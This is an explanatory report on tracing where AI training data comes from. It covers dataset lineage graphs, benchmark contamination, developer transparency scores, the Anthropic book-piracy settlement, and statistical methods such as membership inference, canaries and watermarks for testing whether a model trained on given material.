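This method can recover only what somebody wrote down, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, it misses sources that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide. If the makers write only that their dataset is "based on" another, the model has to infer what they did with it, or record by default that they included it unchanged. The graph also doesn't distinguish an original dataset from one whose makers never named their sources, because both appear at the end of a branch. In the general-purpose part of the graph, 68% of the datasets are at the end of a branch, and it is hard to know how many of them are original.

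The graph is more convincing where the team checked it against the data. If two branches lead back to the same source, the same material may have entered a dataset twice. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes both self_instruct and Alpaca, which itself draws on self_instruct. Counting only exact matches of question and answer, the team measured a redundancy rate of 46%. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combines two datasets, one of which already contained the other, and has a rate of 5%. Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had a rate above 1%. Anyone who adds up the sizes of these datasets will overestimate how much distinct material there is.

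The team also found benchmark questions in training data. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, and a model that has trained on the questions may do well from memory. The training dataset Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions (38%) in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Caco-1.3M did not explicitly include the benchmark, but it drew on two other datasets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, which contain 3,502 and 2,554 of the questions.

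Tracking leaked benchmark questions works much like a food recall. Someone who finds Omni-MATH questions in Caco-1.3M can trace them back to two source datasets, then find the other datasets made from DeepScaleR and warn their users. In all, the team found leaked questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets.

Data is easier to trace than blended cocoa because a program can still find a copied question among a million others. The search fails if someone has rewritten the question, which happens often because many dataset makers use a model to rephrase old problems into new ones. The links in the graph can survive rewriting because they depend on documents rather than matching text.

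### From TheoremQA to OmniThought

One branch of the graph shows how much a user can learn in practice. It runs from TheoremQA, a 2023 benchmark whose questions require the use of a theorem, to OmniThought, a training dataset of worked reasoning from May 2025. OmniThought has nine levels of ancestry, the most in the graph. According to Li and colleagues, material could have travelled from TheoremQA to OmniThought through four other datasets.

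**TheoremQA to Open-Platypus.** The makers of Open-Platypus took in most of the benchmark. Exact matching finds 564 of 799 TheoremQA questions there, or 71%.

**Open-Platypus to OpenHermes-2.5.** OpenHermes-2.5 combines 19 direct sources, including Open-Platypus. It contains 498 of the questions. Someone who knows that OpenHermes-2.5 includes Open-Platypus still has to look up Open-Platypus's own sources to discover the benchmark.

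The graph links OpenHermes-2.5 to WebInstructSub, but the team gives no count of TheoremQA questions in WebInstructSub. From this point on, the evidence for the branch is what the models concluded from the documentation.

**WebInstructSub to DeepMath-103K.** There is no count for DeepMath-103K either. The title of its paper calls it "decontaminated", which means its makers tried to remove benchmark questions. If they removed all the TheoremQA questions, later datasets in the lineage didn't inherit any through DeepMath-103K.

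**DeepMath-103K to OmniThought.** The team reports a count for a later edition, OmniThought-0528, which contains 35 of the 799 questions, or 4%.

The 35 questions may well have come by a shorter path than the one through all of these datasets. The shorter path runs from TheoremQA through MathInstruct, which has 535 of the test questions, and OpenThoughts2-1M, which has 71. It seems likelier because test questions turned up in every dataset on it for which the team gives a count. The text alone can't confirm this, because identical copies of a question don't show which path they took.

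The graph shows users of OmniThought that TheoremQA is one of the dataset's ancestors, and which datasets might have passed the material on. Comparing the text reveals that at least 35 TheoremQA questions are in the later edition, but users can't tell how many other problems are reworded versions of TheoremQA questions. The branch also ends at TheoremQA, so finding out who wrote a particular question would take a separate search.

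Without the graph, the user would have to do all of this by hand. An earlier version of the graph, in *OpenDataArena* (2025), had 43 datasets in just the first four layers of OmniThought-0528's ancestry, and each might have its own web page, paper and code repository.

### Matching the problems themselves

An investigator who doesn't trust the documentation can compare the contents of datasets directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues did this in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) for math problems used in a kind of reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and successful approaches become more likely. Developers have released many datasets of these problems since the start of 2025, often by filtering and recombining older ones. The team calls many of them "openly-closed" because anyone can download the problems but their sources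 remain obscure.

The team collected 13 of these datasets and five older sources that they draw on, and sorted them by release date. A program turned each problem into a short code, with identical text always producing the same code, and used the codes to find the earliest dataset in which each problem appeared. If a problem had no exact match, another program looked for the most similar ones and a researcher decided whether they were the same problem. When too many problems remained unmatched, the researchers studied the style and format of those problems for clues to a missing source, added likely candidates, and ran the search again. They stopped when less than 1% of the problems were still unmatched.

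The team attributed more than 99.7% of 1,450,827 problems to 20 "atomic sources", where someone first collected or created the material. The largest contained 342,217 Chinese school problems, and the second largest contained 296,998 olympiad problems. Few of the newer datasets added much new material. The team also found 36,148 items that closely matched questions in 14 mathematics benchmarks. Some differed from the test question only in formatting, so a simple search for identical text would miss them.

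Comparing the contents of datasets can expose links that nobody documented. Huang and colleagues found that later datasets had reused substantial parts of two of the older sources without explicitly crediting them, which a review of the documentation alone could easily have missed. But the earliest dataset in such a comparison isn't necessarily where a problem began. The team could follow only a few branches back to about 2014, partly because some older papers and datasets are no longer available. The work also took a great deal of manual checking, which would be hard to repeat for a web corpus.

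The results also raise a question about the OmniThought branch. Huang and colleagues attribute about 97,000 problems to the material that DeepMath-103K took from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Li and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K descends from OpenHermes-2.5 through WebInstructSub. Both could be right if WebInstructSub passed on forum questions along with other material. Alternatively, a language model may have mistaken a mention of OpenHermes-2.5 for a statement that somebody had used it. The procedure stores the supporting passage for each link, so a person could check.

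The 99.7% figure should be read as cautiously as a cocoa trader's traceability percentage. Some of the 20 atomic sources have the names of recent datasets, such as DAPO and AReaL-boba, and the team describes their contents as "mixed". In those cases, the tracing seems to have reached only whoever compiled the problems. Another 107,244 problems go back to the forum of Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. Knowing that a problem came from this forum, which has many members, doesn't by itself establish who wrote it or whether the writer agreed to its use.

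The search could continue from there, which it usually can't with cocoa. The investigator could look for the original post, and if it still exists it will probably show a username. But forum members often post contest problems that somebody else wrote, so the username may not be the author's.

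## What is known about the sources of commercial models?

A public dataset usually has a description page, though the page may leave out the sources. The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish much less about their data. Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who score companies on disclosure and from documents made public in lawsuits.

### What developers disclose

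A group of university researchers has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard, since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the December 2025 edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The scores cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, not later releases.

Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then contest the results.

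Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data. They ask for the five largest sources of each kind, such as public datasets, licensed material, work by paid annotators and text from other models. Another five ask about the data itself, including its size and languages and whether an outsider could reproduce it. Converted from percentages to points, the scores were:

| Company | Acquiring data (of 12) | Properties of the data (of 5) |
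|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 each | 0 each |

The averages were 31% for acquisition and 15% for properties, or 25% and 8% without IBM. IBM was the only company to name its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other developers.

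Some of the low scores partly reflect who wrote the report. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written its own. OpenAI wrote its own report but scored only one point on acquisition.

A high score also doesn't establish a chain of custody. A company can earn full marks by naming its five largest sources of each kind, which leaves out the smaller ones and may give little information about who made the material, somewhat as tracing cocoa to a cooperative doesn't identify the farms that grew it.

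The average score on all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed most of the indicators and some of the companies they assessed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the 2024 average for data sourcing as 32%, almost the same as the 31% for acquisition a year later. There are clearer signs that companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but withheld it in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

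### Three kinds of silence

A company that scores zero may be in any of three positions, and an outsider can't tell which from the score:

- **It never knew the source.** The developer may have used a collection whose compiler had already dropped the origins. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, describe this problem in "datasets of datasets", which bundle hundreds of older collections and often lose their documentation.
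- **It knew and kept no record.** Someone who generates training text with ChatGPT can usually find out which model is answering that day. If nobody writes it down, the dataset ends up with the entry "ChatGPT, version unspecified".
- **It knows and does not tell.** The developer has a list of sources and keeps it private.

The cocoa trade has close equivalents. An exporter of cocoa that Trase classes as "indirect" may never have learned where it was grown, while an exporter of "undisclosed" cocoa presumably knows at least whom it paid. Trase has no separate category for beans from a pisteur who knew the farmer but wrote nothing down, so they count as indirect or undisclosed, depending on what the exporter publishes.

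These positions can overlap. Cocoa traders that name their suppliers often can't trace the rest of the chain. If a developer published its source list, the list would probably have similar gaps, with entries such as "web crawl" or the name of a compiled dataset.

The Index lets companies distinguish between information they lack and information they withhold. Wan and colleagues award the point if a company says that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. They generally also award it if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly. This rewards candour, but a company can score the point without the public learning the information.

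### Pirated books at Anthropic

The best-documented example of a developer's sources comes from a lawsuit that three authors brought in 2024 against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had obtained books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without the rights holders' permission. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so the evidence had to come from the company's files.

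According to the *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), an Anthropic co-founder downloaded the Books3 collection in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew that all three collections were pirated, according to the order.

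The company also knew which books it had. Shadow libraries record what they hold better than cocoa cooperatives do. Most of the filenames in Books3 identified the book, and the two larger libraries came with catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs, the numbers publishers use to identify editions.

In 2024 Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, who briefly asked publishers about licences and then began buying printed books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic made its own catalogue of these books and kept the pirated copies it already had.

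Engineers then chose sets of books from this library for "data mixes", the combinations of material they used to train particular models. They made a working copy of each chosen book, cleaned it, and converted it into tokens, which they copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic said it would be impractical even to estimate the number of copies.

Anthropic had three pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*, one from each of three shadow libraries, and at least one scan of a printed copy it had bought. The story would be the same in each, so if an engineer removed duplicates before training, only a record of which file the engineer kept could show whether the model had learned from a pirated copy or a purchased one.

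That difference mattered because Judge William Alsup treated the copies according to how Anthropic had obtained them and what it did with them:

- Training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.
- Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced a paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

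The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads the order as leaving open whether a developer may train on pirated copies, although the judge said in passing that he doubted anyone could justify downloading them.

He also complained that Anthropic had withheld information. The company had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into various data mixes, then took it back in April 2025. It argued that it had needed the pirated books for training, yet it resisted putting on record which of them it had trained on. In this case, the developer knew more than it disclosed. It had a catalogue for provenance and a spreadsheet for at least part of the lineage, but outsiders learned of the spreadsheet only because of the lawsuit.

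The parties settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the pirated library. Another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). AP (2026) reported that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

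The website also has a search page where authors can look up their books. This is a rare case where tracking works, since a writer can start from her own book and find out whether a developer took it. She probably can't find out whether a model learned from it, because the plaintiffs had sought to represent the owners of pirated books whether or not Anthropic had trained on them, and the company used only parts of each collection.

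### Posts taken from search results

A developer can also get web text from a scraping service, a company that collects pages for its customers. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued three such businesses (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and the AI search company Perplexity in federal court in New York.

Reddit charges some companies for access to its posts and tries to block others from copying them. In a complaint, Reddit alleged that scrapers avoided those blocks by getting around Google's defences against automated searches and copying the posts from its search results. Reddit also alleged that Perplexity was a customer of the scrapers.

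Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. According to Reddit's complaint, Perplexity's service repeated the contents within hours. If this account is right, the text must have passed through Google, but the test alone can't show which scraper collected it.

If the scraper obtained posts by the alleged route, Reddit's logs would show a visit from Google, which had permission, but not the scraper or its customer. The customer might see a Reddit address on every post, and so know where the text first appeared, but not know how the supplier obtained it. Reddit's complaint was mainly about text used to answer users' questions, not to train models, but a developer could buy training data by the same route.

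### People behind paid data

Developers also pay people to write answers, rate responses and label images, often through vendors such as Turing and Mercor. This looks like the easiest kind of data to trace, because somebody hired these people and gave them instructions. A vendor also needs some record of whom to pay, just as an apple packing house keeps growers' names so that it can pay them.

Very little of this reaches the public. Three of the Index's twelve acquisition indicators measure whether companies disclose details of newly commissioned human work: its main sources, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored on none of the three. OpenAI scored on at most one, because it earned only one point across all twelve.

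IBM scored on all three, which shows that a developer can answer these questions. But under the Index, a developer can also score by stating that a vendor holds the information or that a contract keeps it secret, so a point for "data laborer practices" doesn't guarantee that outsiders can find out what a worker earned. A business choosing between models may therefore learn the vendor's name but nothing about the workers.

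The developer may not know much more. If the vendor knows who wrote the answers but sends them finished without saying, the developer never learns it. Whether the developer could find out depends on what its contract lets it ask for.

Wan and colleagues report that little is known about developers' licensing contracts with publishers and online platforms, including what they cost and how much individual creators receive. A developer can name a platform as its licensed source without showing that the people who wrote the posts were paid.

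### Answers from a rival's model

The last of these intermediaries is another model. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

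Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. So the US and Chinese governments seem to disagree mainly about whether the practice is acceptable.

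Accounts also differ on how important distillation is. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. A full log of the copied answers might not settle this, because it would show how much text a developer took but not how much the text helped. Measuring that would require comparing the model with a version trained without the text.

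A company that collects millions of answers from a rival's model must know it is doing so. The rival may know too, because the requests pass through its servers, whereas cocoa farmers have no comparable way to see where their beans go. However, a customer can hide its identity by using false accounts or a reseller.

The Index has an indicator for this kind of source, and companies earn the point by naming any models from which their own is derived. Seven companies earned it, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their scores don't refute the US accusation, which may concern later models. The Index also scores only what companies disclose, so it can't detect a source they leave out.

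### Does fear of lawsuits discourage records?

Researchers often say that copyright law gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data. Longpre and colleagues write of "perverse incentives", since describing its data may make a company more likely to be sued. Wan and colleagues also name copyright litigation as a reason for secrecy.

The companies give other reasons. For 27 of the 100 indicators, the Index records a standard response from Anthropic that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects competitive advantage. Google says that disclosing its training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. These explanations may be sincere, but a company that feared lawsuits would be unlikely to say so in a public report.

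Liability can also encourage disclosure. The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want to know about the data because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models by pointing to rivals' use of pirated data.

There is much less evidence for the further claim that developers avoid keeping records at all, and Anthropic is a counterexample. By the time it began buying printed books, it had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated ones "for legal reasons", according to company files quoted by the court. In response, it changed how it acquired books but kept cataloguing them. The records were useful to its engineers, who were testing how different selections of books affected the models.

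Anthropic may not be typical, though. Lawsuits can only uncover records that exist, so a developer that decided early on not to keep any would be less likely to appear in the evidence. Other developers may also conclude from the $1.5 billion settlement that a catalogue of titles makes it easier to calculate what they owe. Books would usually be identifiable without a catalogue because the files contain the title and author, but forum posts or short passages would be harder to identify once a program had stripped out their web addresses.

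In the US, a company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that loses electronic records it should have kept. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party, or may enter judgment against it.

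Missing information can also hurt a developer in court, because fair use is a defence that the accused company has to prove. Judge Alsup held the gaps in the record against Anthropic.

But the duty applies to existing records and doesn't require a developer to write down where each file came from before anyone has threatened to sue. So if fear of liability does reduce record-keeping, it probably does so when an engineer downloads a collection and decides whether to note the source.

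Longpre and colleagues suggest that authorities consider a safe harbour, meaning some legal protection for organisations that give regulators and the public the necessary information about their datasets. This could persuade a developer to publish a list of sources it already has. It would help less if nobody recorded a source, unless the developer knew about the protection before collecting the data.

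## Can origin be tested in the finished product?

When a record of origin is missing or secret, an investigator can sometimes test the goods instead, as the Kona coffee growers did. Researchers have tried something similar with AI models by looking for traces of their training data in how they behave.

### How laboratories test food and timber

Plants take up water and minerals from the place where they grow. Hydrogen and oxygen have lighter and heavier forms, called stable isotopes, and the proportion of heavy to light in rainwater varies with temperature, altitude and distance from the sea. Plant tissue partly preserves that proportion. The soil also leaves a pattern of trace elements in the plant, such as strontium and zinc. The Kona growers' tests compared ratios of such elements because roasting drives off water but leaves them behind.

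A laboratory may be able to use DNA to match a log to a local population of trees, because neighbouring trees of one species tend to be related. DNA tests work less well for a crop if farmers in many countries plant the same few varieties, and heavy processing can destroy the DNA.

Many laboratories test the origin of honey with nuclear magnetic resonance. They place a sample in a strong magnet and send radio pulses through it. The hydrogen atoms then give off a signal with peaks for the sugars, acids and other compounds. The pattern of peaks depends partly on the region and the flowers.

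None of these measurements identifies a place by itself. The laboratory also needs a reference library, a collection of samples whose origin is certain, usually because someone reliable gathered them on site. Analysts measure these samples to work out how the values vary from place to place. They can then test whether a new sample fits its claimed origin, or estimate where it most likely came from.

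Sanctions following the invasion of Ukraine gave sellers of Russian and Belarusian wood a reason to lie about its origin. In *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024) built a library of 900 samples from Eastern Europe and combined isotopes and trace elements in one statistical model. They used it to test claimed origins and to estimate where wood came from. The test rejected 40% to 60% of simulated false claims, depending on how large an area the seller claimed, and seldom rejected a true one. The estimates were typically off by 180 to 230 kilometres, which can put a tree in the wrong country. Although the test misses about half of false claims, it is still a deterrent because a trader who lies about many shipments will probably be caught eventually.

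Blending complicates all these methods, because a mixture of beans from two regions has intermediate values that may match a third region or none. If nobody has collected reference samples from a place, a product from there may look falsely labelled or seem to come from somewhere else. Honey laboratories often keep their reference collections private, so a packer whose honey fails can't easily check whether the collection includes similar honeys.

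Laboratories also can't test for facts that leave no mark on the product, such as child labour.

A foundation model combines far more sources than any bag of coffee, and permission to use a text leaves no trace in the model. Testing the model can at most show that a text was in the training data, so someone would still have to find out whether the developer had a right to use it.

### Testing for one document

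Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test statistically whether a given text or image was in its training data. The idea came from medical genetics, where researchers realised that a study's published statistics could reveal whether a certain person had been in the group with the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied it to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, including to models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

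Most versions of the test use the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each piece of a text. Loss tends to be lower on text that the model has trained on. The investigator computes the loss for the disputed document and counts the document as part of the training data if the loss is below some threshold. But simple or clichéd text also has a low loss, so the test produces false positives.

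*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes membership inference as a choice between two cases. Either the item comes from the training data ("IN"), or it comes from the same population but the model never trained on it ("OUT"). The true-positive rate is the share of IN items that the tester calls IN, and the false-positive rate is the share of OUT items that the tester calls IN. A stricter threshold for calling an item IN lowers both rates.

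OUT is the null hypothesis, the assumption that the investigator must show to be implausible. The seller's claim has the same role in Mortier and colleagues' timber test.

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) reports a range of tests on four open models that generate sound or music. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best test found about 17% of the training clips of TANGO, which had a fairly small training set, but only 1.4% of those of AudioGen, which had a larger one.

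Suppose that a sound library owns 10,000 clips and that a developer used 200 of them.

- With a test as good as the one for TANGO, the library correctly flags 34 of the 200. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98 clips. Only 34 of the 132 flagged clips, or about a quarter, were in the training data.
- With a test as weak as the one for AudioGen, it correctly flags about 3 clips and wrongly flags the same 98.
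- If the developer had used 5,000 of the clips, the TANGO test would correctly flag 850 and wrongly flag 50, so 94% of the accusations would be right.

The first and last cases use the same test but have different base rates. The base rate is the share of the library's clips that the developer used, and the library doesn't know that share when it starts testing.

### Who knows the error rate?

The example assumes that the library knows its false-positive rate is 1%. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model.

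The false-positive rate is how often the test flags a document that the model's developers left out of the training data. Measuring it directly means training many models without the document and counting how many the test flags anyway. A researcher with a small model and a known dataset can do this. An outsider who suspects a commercial developer doesn't have the rest of the corpus or the training recipe, and couldn't afford to train the models.

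Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, usually a set of documents that the model certainly never saw. These "non-members" play the part of a reference library. Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each way of choosing them:

- **Documents newer than the model.** A newspaper could compare its old articles with ones it published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the test may be separating old from new, not seen from unseen.
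- **Documents from just before and just after the cutoff.** These resemble each other more closely. However, the comparison works only for documents published around that date, and the developer may have last copied the newspaper's site a year earlier. Developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate either.
- **Unpublished drafts.** An author could compare a published text with drafts that never left her computer. The trouble is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

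The team illustrates the problem with drafts by supposing that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its corpus, its model would still predict the published version better than a version about Leo Osborne, because the corpus would still contain reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. Someone who compared how well the model predicted each version would wrongly conclude that it had trained on the books.

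This seems like a strong objection to using the test as proof in court. It matters less to a developer checking its own model for leaks, since the developer knows what is in the training data and can hold some back for comparison.

Sometimes an auditor can't lawfully hold any comparison material. Almost nobody may possess images of child sexual abuse, for example, even to check that a developer hasn't trained on them. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) imitated this situation in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* by using harmless pictures and hiding one category at a time from the auditor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a leading test found an average of 1.4% of the training images in the hidden category, barely better than chance. A different method, which predicts a suitable threshold for each image, found 3.8%, which is a real improvement but still misses most of the images.

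### Copies of the same article

Even if an investigator somehow knew the false-positive rate for a document that was absent from the corpus, near-copies could still mislead her. A news agency's story may run in dozens of newspapers with small changes, and a model trained on one version will also predict the others well.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how badly this affects the test. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, by training each further on a modest amount of news text, and varied which articles each copy saw. They had found near-copies of 200 of the articles, and another 100 had none.

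The team set the test's false-positive rate at 1%, using models trained on neither the article nor any near-copy. When the team then tried models trained on a near-copy but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the false-positive rate stayed at about 1% to 2%.

Removing duplicates before training didn't solve this. The team deleted articles at least 80% alike by its measure and retrained. With the test now set to a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the remaining looser copies still caused false positives for 92% to 99% of the articles. Full paraphrases, which share almost no phrases with the original, caused them for only 10%. The test therefore seems to respond mainly to shared wording.

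The exact article did leave some extra signal, which an investigator could use if she knew which near-copies were in the corpus. In one trial with eight near-copies, the test still had a false-positive rate of 70% when the team recalibrated it to allow for one of them, and 6% when they allowed for four. But nobody outside the developer is likely to know which near-copies are there. The 99.7% figure also comes from fine-tuning, which may leave stronger traces of an article than pre-training on trillions of tokens, so it isn't an error rate for commercial models.

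Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often mistake items similar to the training data for items in it. They imagined an accused company using this finding in court to discredit an auditor. The objection would be reasonable, because a membership test would have little chance of distinguishing Anthropic's pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel from the copy it bought and scanned, which the court treated differently.

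The test is good at detecting whether the model saw the article or something very like it. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report only this unless they can rule out near-copies. They say an auditor needs outside records, such as access logs, signed lists of files or the training set itself, to show that a developer used one exact file.

### Pooling many works

Someone who owns a whole collection can pool weak evidence from many items. Researchers call this dataset inference. Proboszcz and colleagues took a set of suspect clips and an equal number of clips that the model had never seen. They ran several membership tests on every clip, combined the results into one score per clip, and checked whether the suspect clips had a significantly higher average. The number of clips needed varied greatly:

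| Model | Suspect clips needed for a significant result |
|---|---|
| TANGO | 20 |
| FIGARO | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 300 |
| AudioGen | 900 |

A record company could supply 900 recordings. Most musicians couldn't, as the team acknowledges.

Dataset inference also works on some models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records or sales figures. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) combines hundreds of weak signals into a fingerprint for each table. One signal comes from giving the model some rows of the table with deliberately wrong answers, then asking it about the same rows. The model may still answer correctly if it trained on the table, but otherwise it has little except the wrong answers to rely on. The fingerprint scored as high as 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is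 perfect, though the result depended heavily on the model.

Pooling strengthens the signal, but the test still needs good non-members. Proboszcz and colleagues, who had them because the models' makers had set some clips aside, urge other developers to do the same. A musician suing a company would have to use unreleased recordings, which may differ from the released ones in quality or style. Zhang and colleagues' point about drafts applies here too. If the comparison is fair, a positive result shows that the model learned from the collection or from close copies of it, but it doesn't show which songs the model learned from.

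### Marks planted before publication

An owner can avoid having to find fair non-members by creating them in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site hide a string of random characters, called a canary, in the code of each article's page, where normally only a crawler will read it. The site picks the string at random from a large set and keeps a list of the ones it could have picked.

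Later, the site measures the model's loss on every string in the set and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted string, that string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top *k* of *N* strings is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 possible strings, counting a top-ten rank as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. The site doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about the rest of the corpus.

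A developer can easily filter out a string of gibberish, so other researchers hide the mark in the content. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for computer programs. The tool picks a variable in a file and generates a list of equally natural names for it, so that `total` might become `amount` or `result`. The program runs the same with any of them. The programmer publishes one version chosen at random and keeps the others private. An auditor then checks, across all the files, whether the model rates the published versions as more likely than the private ones more often than chance would explain. The method detected more than 90% of the small code collections used in training, with false detections limited to 5%. The best earlier method detected about 54%.

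The auditor needs the probability the model assigns to each word, which commercial services usually don't reveal. Qu and colleagues think a court could order a company to provide these probabilities.

Watermarks run through the text itself. A program secretly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones when it writes. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect the preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model could watermark the model's answers and test the rival's model for the preference.

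A mark is this field's closest equivalent to a lot number that stays in the product. It can show that a model trained on the marked version or on a copy that kept the mark. In principle, a publisher could give each customer a differently marked copy and find out whose copy a developer had used, which an ordinary membership test can't do. But marks can't help trace material already published without them, including nearly all of today's web text. A developer may also destroy a mark by rewriting the text, even without knowing it is there.

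### Getting the text back out

Sometimes a model repeats a document. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times gave ChatGPT the opening of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan, and the model continued it word for word. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence that a model was trained on the document, provided that the passage is long and distinctive and the prompt doesn't reveal it. A model might complete "1 2 3 4" correctly without having been trained on any particular document, but it is very unlikely to produce 50 tokens of a news story by chance, because so many other continuations would have made sense.

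The chance of an accidental match also grows with the number of attempts. If an investigator tries *P* prompts and each could plausibly lead to any of *U* equally likely passages, that chance is roughly *P*/*U* at most. Nobody can calculate *U* exactly, but it is enormous for a long passage of ordinary prose.

Extracting a text from a model shows that the training data included it in some form, but not which copy was used. Failing to extract it is almost no evidence that it was absent, because models can't reproduce most of their training data.

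*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests for partial repetition instead. The method involves giving a model the start of a document, collecting many continuations, and measuring how much wording they share with the real one. Anyone can try this on a commercial service, since it needs only the text the model produces. On Wikipedia passages, the method scored up to 0.64 with GPT-3.5 models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That score may overstate how well the method works, because the articles counted as training data were older than those counted as unseen. The method worked less well on more recent models such as GPT-4o. If developers continue to suppress repetition, outsiders will probably lose some of their best evidence, even though the developers may be using the same data as before.

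### Searching an open corpus

Investigators use all these tests to infer what is in a corpus they can't see. If the corpus is open, they can search it instead.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes both its OLMo models and their training data. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in that data. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches and shows documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because it uses an index built in advance.

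A match proves that the words are in the corpus, with no false-positive rate to estimate, but not that the model produced them because of the matching document. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the model may have learned the underlying fact from others that word it differently. The tool also repeats any mistakes in the corpus, such as a newspaper article listed under the address of a site that copied it.

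Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for their models, because outsiders lack access to the training data. Either company could build such an index for its own use or let an auditor query it. Cryptographers are developing proofs of training, which might let a developer show what data it used without publishing it, but these too would require the developer to have kept its data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

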